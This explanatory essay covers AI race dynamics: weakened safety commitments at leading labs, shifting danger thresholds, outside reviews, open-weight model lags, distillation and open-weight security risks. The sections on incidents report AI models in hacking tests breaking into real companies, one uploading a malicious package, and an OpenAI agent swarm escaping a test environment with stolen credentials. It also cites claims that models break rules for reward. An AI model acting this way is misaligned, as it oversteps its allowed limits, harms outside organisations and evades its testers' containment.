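| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | If rivals lack similar safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause | Loosen its own only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause | May lower its own once a rival has passed a danger threshold or is about to, while urging the US government to regulate |
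| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause | Keeps its existing safeguards, but promises stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead |

Anthropic explains its reasoning in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026). It argues that if one developer paused and others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The more demanding items, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, are among the industry recommendations. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

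Anthropic now offers its strongest safeguards only if it is clearly ahead or if its rivals have them too. This is close to what the 2013 model predicts, since the leader's safety level in that model rises in proportion to its lead when information is public. The second condition resembles mutual care in the earlier two-company example with low enmity. Anthropic has also promised to make a serious effort to match any rival's safeguard that works better than its own and costs about the same. Williams and Freund welcome this promise because it could raise standards.

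But a company that cared only about the world's safety might adopt the same clauses if it believed that a less careful rival would otherwise win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* called this motive a saviour premium. Readers can't tell from a policy's wording whether ambition or worry produced it. In the model, acting from worry instead of ambition doesn't do much to prevent a race, because every developer can believe that its rivals are less careful, and all of them then go faster.

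In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It wrote that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. It added that a single company might find it impossible to build the strongest safeguards, and cited a judgement by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". This explains why Anthropic couldn't promise the safeguards, but not why it stopped promising to pause without them, for which it relied on the argument about rivals.

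Observers disagree about how much was lost when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to withdraw its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but he accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that nothing in the new policy would prevent the release of a dangerous model, and that the company commits itself to safety only while it is in the lead. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would break, but they worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

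Anthropic is no longer obliged to pause, but it clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to do so whenever it thought this appropriate. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In the race models, such statements have little effect because a team that can change its mind gives its rivals no reason to slow down.

By 2026 Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause alone, and the other two leading developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had said that their safeguards might depend on what rivals did. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model whose remaining risk it rated high, and from further developing one whose remaining risk it rated critical. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a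 high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 that it would put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps, if a model approached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

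### Thresholds that move

A framework can also weaken without mention of rivals if the company redefines a danger level or decides that a model hasn't reached it. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is a good example because the documents give exact dates.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached AI R&D-4, the level at which a model could do all the work of a junior researcher, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Reaching the level would have required the company to make an affirmative case, a written argument that it had identified and reduced the risks of models pursuing the wrong goals. Two weeks later, when it was becoming difficult to show that this requirement did not apply, Anthropic dropped it and replaced the level with a higher one in version 3.0 of its Responsible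 Scaling Policy. The company had already done some of the same work voluntarily by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had made a similar but smaller change in May 2025, when it first activated its ASL-3 protections, which are meant to keep people from stealing its models or using them to make weapons. It amended a footnote so that the security standard excluded all sophisticated insiders as threats, rather than only the most sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor.

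Anthropic's current threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled its pace for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Outside reviewers have been less ready than the company to place its models below this threshold. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the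 company's early-warning threshold.

Around the same time, Anthropic wrote in a filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's findings with the policy and judged that the company had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

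None of this shows that Anthropic hid a danger, and METR agreed that the danger was low. But it does show a weakness in any promise that takes effect at a threshold. If crossing the threshold would force a company to stop, the company has a reason to decide that it hasn't crossed. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as an argument for its new policy, under which admitting to a crossing has milder consequences. The new policy makes it easier for the company to be honest, but it does so by giving up the commitment.

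### Delays and tests that companies accepted

In the race models, teams can take precautions, and real companies have taken some expensive ones. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its newest model so that researchers could build better protection against its use for hacking. Amodei said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the decision more broadly, as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

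Six weeks without a new product is a real sacrifice in a market where revenue can multiply several times in a year, but it sets a company back less in the race itself. The company loses sales and gives rivals a chance to catch up in the market, but it can keep training its next model and use the finished one in its own research. Unlike a precaution in the 2013 race model, a release delay slows development only if the lost revenue would have paid for computing power, or if the staff who build the safeguards would otherwise have worked on the next model.

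Either a comfortable lead, as in the 2013 model, or growing caution across the industry could explain the delay. The evidence against the model would be stronger if a company that was clearly behind accepted a long delay.

Amodei argues that competition can raise standards, in what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks recruits who turned down other companies to tell those companies which responsible practice decided their choice. Amodei writes that the other companies nearly always take more interest in a practice once several recruits have cited it. He adds that the effect is stronger for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field and commercial pressure to cut safety is very real. Amodei has an interest in this account, and nobody has counted the practices that spread this way.

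Some of Anthropic's safety measures spread to other companies. Within a few months of its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. By Williams and Freund's count, 11 other companies now have such a framework. Companies could also copy the weaker 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

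Developers have also let competitors and outsiders examine their models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results, which included faults in both companies' systems. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that autumn and reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. Such exchanges would be unlikely in a purely hostile race, but OpenAI and Anthropic tested models that were already on sale, so neither had to delay a launch.

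Safety work can even run ahead of schedule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* include a goal to build an internal system that finds ways around the filters against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do this at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders the company pays for the same work, combined. Anthropic planned to finish by January 2027 and did so in October 2026, after comparing the system with reward programmes that had run from April to September. The company chose the goal and judged the result itself. Because the system also automates work that helps to get products out faster, it is the kind of precaution that a race should reward.

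### Protection that customers don't pay for

Customers punish some failures. A bank will not buy a chatbot that leaks account details, and a programmer will stop using an assistant that deletes files. Companies can therefore earn money by preventing these accidents, as early critics of the race model argued. It is unclear how far this incentive extends.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) distinguishes accidents that harm a product's users from those that harm other people. Market pressure reinforces legal liability for the first kind and for small risks in general, so companies have good reasons to prevent them. Trout finds market pressure insufficient for rare catastrophes that mostly harm people who don't use the product. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, favours compulsory insurance for them, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend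 on that remedy.

One reason is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could cause a disaster costing $5 trillion, and a new safeguard would lower the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is worth $5 billion to society. It is worth only $500 million to the company, which would be bankrupt after the first $500 billion in losses, so the company would refuse to pay $1 billion for it. The company would bear the full cost of a smaller accident, such as an embarrassing one that costs $100 million.

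Trout adds several reasons why competition makes matters worse. Safety research costs money up front, and rivals can then use the results without paying. A serious accident at one company would damage the reputation of the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged that of nuclear power, so the company responsible would bear only part of the harm. Companies fighting to survive also put too much of their research into whatever wins market share, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

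The record fits this argument fairly well, with one clear exception. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons, at what it calls reasonable cost, even though they protect people who aren't its customers and few customers would have asked for them. But it moved a much more expensive protection, against theft of a model by a state, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Competition seems to leave room for cheap precautions against catastrophe but not for expensive ones. The delay of November 2026 is harder to classify, because the victims of hacking would include many of the company's own customers.

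### Models that broke into real companies

In the summer of 2026, several developers discovered that their models had attacked real organisations during tests. Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company had given its Claude models hacking tasks and told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The models broke into outside systems, and one, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal their actions.

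CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also cites reports on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and a report from the UK's AI Security Institute. It uses these reports as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules when this helps them get a reward.

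Haste may have caused these failures, since a company that hurries has less time to check its test environments. Similar mistakes at four competing companies within a few months suggest that models' hacking abilities had improved faster than testers' ability to contain them.

Explanations other than competition also fit these incidents. Careful organisations misconfigure computers too, and the AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to launch, had to report an incident. The models' behaviour also contributed, since a more cautious model would have stopped when it saw evidence that its targets were real. The tests themselves were a precaution, because they checked for dangerous abilities, and a developer that never ran them would have had no incident to disclose. To show that competition was responsible, an investigator would need evidence that a company had skipped a planned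 check or refused staff more time because of a rival's schedule. Anthropic found a configuration error and a reckless model, but that doesn't establish why the error wasn't caught before the test began.

The incidents count against the 2013 model's assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. Meta was well behind the leaders on public scores, yet its AI model harmed another company. Versions of the 2013 model in which every developer's carelessness adds to the risk are closer to what happened.

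### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the best-known comparison of developers' safety practices, the AI Safety Index. It collects public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts then grades each company. The edition of December 2025 covered eight companies, using 35 indicators in six areas:

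| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company received better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI at or above human level.

The three leading companies had the three highest grades. The model would predict this pattern if weaker teams were cutting precautions to catch up, but there are simpler explanations. The leaders have more money for safety staff, and governments and journalists watch them more closely. The index also rewards disclosure, so a careful company that publishes little may get a worse grade than a less careful one that publishes a lot. The low marks for existential safety fit Trout's argument that companies neglect the rarest and largest risks, although they could also mean that nobody yet knows what a good plan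 would look like.

### Why nobody can read off the safety level

Testing times, frameworks and grades measure effort, but the safety level (s) in the race model is a probability, and nobody knows how much a given amount of effort changes it. A week of well-chosen tests may achieve more than six months of poor ones.

Three years without a disaster are only weak evidence that the risk is low. The chance of getting through three years safely would be 97 per cent if the risk were 1 per cent a year, and still 73 per cent if it were 10 per cent a year. The risk from past models may also be a poor guide to the risk from future ones.

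Outsiders also see only what companies choose to disclose. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The company told them that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition therefore limits what outsiders can learn about its effects on safety.

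Even an exact measure of s would not show how much the race lowers it, because there are no similar companies without rivals for comparison. The closest alternative is to compare one company at two times. OpenAI was well ahead when it spent about six months testing GPT-4, but had close rivals by 2025, when it reportedly gave testers days. Between 2023 and 2025, it also automated many of its tests, lost several senior safety researchers and began releasing models far more often. Any of these changes could have shortened the tests, and competition may have caused some of them.

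## What openness has done to the race since 2023

Bostrom expected that if the leading developers published their work, more developers would be close behind them. Since 2023 the leaders have published less about how they build their best models, and most of the openness has come from companies that trail them. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have given away powerful models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have sold access to their best models but kept the models on computers they control.

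An open-weight release also gives away less than Bostrom had in mind. Anyone can run and modify the model, but the weights don't show how to train the next one. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Few developers release all of these. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the information about training data that the official definition of open source requires. Some of these developers publish papers about their methods, and those papers are closer to what Bostrom meant.

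### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. They take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and look up when a closed model first scored as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with a single index designed for comparing models over several years, and counted only closed models that the public could use. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

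Moonshot was 64 days behind when it released Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day every day since, because nobody has released a better open-weight model. If a developer released a new model every three months and each was two months behind at release, the lag would vary between two and five months. Any figure for the lag therefore depends on whether it is measured at the release or on the day of writing.

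Raschka's figures show no steady trend in the lag of open models when it is counted to the release date. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The research group Epoch AI, using its own general index, put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the first part of 2026. The larger change came earlier, in July 2023, with Meta's Llama 2, which the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis describes as the first open model to approach the frontier.

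Researchers measure hacking ability separately because it is one of the more dangerous things an open model can spread. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared open and closed models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index. The best open-weight model in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The lag of 6-7 months is counted to October, but Lambert's timeline dates GLM-5.3 to August, so the lag at its release was only four or five months.

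The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap between open and closed models by their release dates. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released nearly seven months earlier on the 32-step attack. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model may get stuck in a long attack for lack of planning ability rather than hacking skill.

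CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also examined GLM-5.2. It found that the model was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February 2026, but only about as capable overall as one from December 2025.

| Measurement | Ability | Clock stops | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average over time | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average over time | 4 |
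| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | Release | 6 |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 December 2026 | 3 (2 at release) |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | Release | 6–10 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Release | 4–7 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Release | 4 |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 |

CAISI used one set of tests and one way of measuring the lag, and found that GLM-5.2 was relatively strong at hacking. Comparing only Raschka's three months with Barry's six or seven might suggest that open models are especially weak at it, but those two figures describe different models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Epoch's comparison.

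The measured lag of open models may depend more on the choice of tests than on the skill being tested. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models trail by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. If so, many published estimates of the lag are too low.

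Mozilla's analysts instead compared models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. They found open models about 4.4 months behind but improving faster, with task lengths doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That projection is doubtful, because a company that catches up by learning from the leader can't pass it in the same way. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

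### The leader's closest rivals

The open-weight lag shows how many developers are near the frontier, but the leader's closest rivals keep their models closed. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's general index with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Epoch equates the average open-weight gap of 8 points with about four months. At that rate, Google was about six weeks behind the leaders. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 174.

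This matters for Bostrom's argument because, in the 2013 race model with public information, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up. If every open-weight model disappeared, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be within a few months of one another. Recent open releases therefore can't be the main reason the leaders feel hurried. Open releases matter more in versions of the model where a trailing developer can also cause a disaster.

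Older openness does help explain the three-way race at the top. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and all three companies built on it. People also carried knowledge between companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the founders of Mistral, a French company that released its first open-weight model in September 2023, came from Meta and DeepMind. As Goertzel pointed out in 2016, employees can still leave a company that stops publishing. But hiring them doesn't guarantee success. Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals in 2025 with extremely large pay offers, and was still well behind the leaders in late 2026.

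### Learning from a rival's answers

A company can also learn from a stronger closed model through distillation, in which it asks that model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This works even if the stronger model's owner releases only a product.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for the answer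 to a hard question once and can then reuse it.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress this explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave a number, and both have an interest in their answer, since the US government wants to show that its limits on chip exports work and Chinese developers want credit for their research.

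The documents don't settle the matter either. They show that distillation is common, but the projects Reuters describes mostly trained smaller models, and some learned from old ones. A paper from February 2026 relied on GPT-4o, which was almost two years old. Distillation also can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities, and the Shanghai researchers warned that too much of it could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation could explain why followers stay a few months behind the leaders without overtaking them, because they can't copy a model's answers before they have access to it. But followers who learned mainly from papers would show the same pattern.

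Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

### Has computing power become the main difference?

Bostrom reasoned that if everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If models improved only through more computing power, this sevenfold difference should have left Chinese developers much more than three months behind. The figures are a rough guide because they show where the chips are, and a company can rent chips abroad.

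Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, offered one explanation on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each. Kaplan added that outsiders had usually overestimated how many calculations the models took, but still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

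These statements are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use a great deal of computing power. A company with more computing power can test more ideas, even if it trains its final model cheaply.

All of this is consistent with Bostrom's prediction, which assumed that developers shared their algorithms. The leaders have stopped sharing theirs, so algorithms still separate one company from another. Kaplan's account strengthens the worry about openness in Bostrom's default sense. If better algorithms drive most progress, a leader that published them would give away most of its advantage. An open-weight release by a follower gives away much less, because it contains the result of the research but not the method. Distillation similarly passes on some of a model's abilities but not the method used to develop them.

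Closed companies may also have an advantage that openness can't remove. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) names continual training on user feedback as an area where closed developers could pull ahead. Companies that give away their weights mostly don't see how people use their models, so they have less of this feedback to train on than companies that sell access.

### Companies that changed course

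OpenAI became less open in stages. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. It never released the weights of GPT-3. In its technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, data, computing power or training method, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that month that the company had been wrong to share so much, and that competition was for the moment a more important reason than safety to withhold details.

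Seven years earlier, Sutskever had told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. It did, but the timing depended more on the market than on any measure of danger. A company that closes to protect its sales will also withhold findings that are harmless to share, and may withhold some that would help other people's safety work. Other companies have also become less open. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months.

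DeepSeek, by contrast, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 reasons through a problem before it answers, and according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, then released those too.

Within days, Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. A few days later he said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though not all his colleagues agreed. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. Altman's first response is the clearest example of a leading developer hurrying because of an open release, but an equally cheap closed model might have had the same effect.

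In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. It had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests, and Altman pointed out that nobody could recall the weights once they were released. Before the release, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy fell short of the company's threshold for high risk.

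Meta had learned early that a release of weights can't be undone. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on the open internet. Meta released later versions openly. In a July 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg explained that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to AI models. Meta earns its money from advertising and benefits if AI is cheap, which is Bostrom's point about complementary assets. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends the essay as one of the clearest statements of the case for openness. A year after the essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, and the first of its new Muse models, in April 2026, came without weights. Lambert's October lecture lists both Muse and Llama among the open-weight families, so Meta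 has not given up open release altogether.

Governments can also restrict the sharing of AI technology. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

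Chinese companies supply most of the best open-weight models, so applying such a rule strictly could lengthen the open-weight lag more than any decision by an American company. Published technology is exempt, since nobody can recall it. Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in September that Washington had recently debated banning open models and decided against it.

A developer that starts open can therefore easily close its next model, but it cannot close one it has already released openly. Bostrom suggested that moving from closed to open might be easier than the reverse. That must be true for any single model, but OpenAI has changed its general policy in both directions. The history also supports his doubt that openness would reassure rivals. OpenAI's promise to publish lasted only a few years, and a competitor would now be unwise to rely on a similar promise from anyone.

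### What companies reveal about unreleased models

Developers publish a good deal about what their models can do, mostly in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, the tests it went through and its known faults. A system card usually appears when the model is released, but sometimes later or not at all. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks before publishing its model card, and in April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

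Raschka notes that the leading developers may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer than the published one. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public can't see what happens inside AI developers. It proposes to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

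Two companies have started to share pretraining loss, a more direct measure that developers rarely disclose. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures since GPT-3.5 as part of a proposal for pacing, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. It doesn't capture what the model learns in the second stage, when developers train it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. In the race models, such disclosure can make a race safer or more dangerous.

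Outside evaluators can check a company's claims without giving rivals its secrets. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and METR (2026) published its review. METR later studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under an arrangement that let it state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on evidence the company had redacted. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

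This comes close to the partial openness that Bostrom recommended, but readers have to trust METR about evidence they can't see, and METR depends on companies for access. METR noted that Anthropic's February report on automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence, including its own tests and monitoring. A company that disliked a reviewer's conclusions could decline to share such evidence next time.

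### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. To get information for a task, they had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links them to the Hugging Face investigation. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns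 or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak had been told that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. The researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

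OpenAI did not specify what information the researchers had mishandled, and Korbak said he had received no further details. Outsiders can't tell whether the company punished honest safety work or a real breach. Either is possible, because evaluators often need the same information about an AI system that competitors want. Bostrom thought sharing safety information was clearly good if little else got out with it. If employees don't know which information a company lets them share, they may share less than it allows.

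### What open weights make possible

Some safety research requires a model's weights, because researchers can't study its internal workings, or retrain it and see which faults return, through a chat window. AISI uses open-weight models for part of its work on understanding how models behave. Outsiders can also test such a model without its developer's permission, and nobody can redact their results. The weaknesses that critics of open weights cite are known partly because of this testing.

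Open weights also limit what a few companies can control. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it and keep it, whereas the owner of a closed model can change it, withdraw it or raise its price. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who identify cassava diseases with a model small enough to run offline on a phone. Open models can also be cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

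Open weights have let more people use AI, but the political problem is mainly about who controls the most powerful systems. A farmer who uses a model on a phone has no influence over what Anthropic or Moonshot builds next. Open weights weaken the leading companies' power over customers far more than their power over the direction of AI.

The security argument for open models is that defenders need strong tools too. Many organisations can't send their code to another company, but they can search it for flaws with an open model on their own computers. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees open models as providing balance between attackers and defenders. In early October Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos, which Anthropic in April considered too dangerous at hacking for general release, had accidentally become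 open-weight. Lambert judged GLM-5.3 to be as capable as Mythos, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of disaster.

A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the earlier judgement, but admitted being nervous about it and having made "fine" sound too comfortable. A rise in discovered flaws is ambiguous evidence, because it can mean that attackers have better tools or that defenders are finding and repairing more. Closed models also contributed to the rise.

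### What nobody can take back

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users, add safeguards and withdraw the model. According to AISI, the developer permanently loses all these options once the weights are public. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests still helps a little, but people with the weights can often undo this training. In AISI's tests, safeguards provided little protection. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the same model refused none of the risky hacking or biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI.

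Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that, in a test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. A user would only have had to visit a malicious website. Lambert replies that an attacker would still need to set up the site and bring people to it. That is true, but the model makes it cheap to do the step that requires the most skill, and its developer can't switch the model off.

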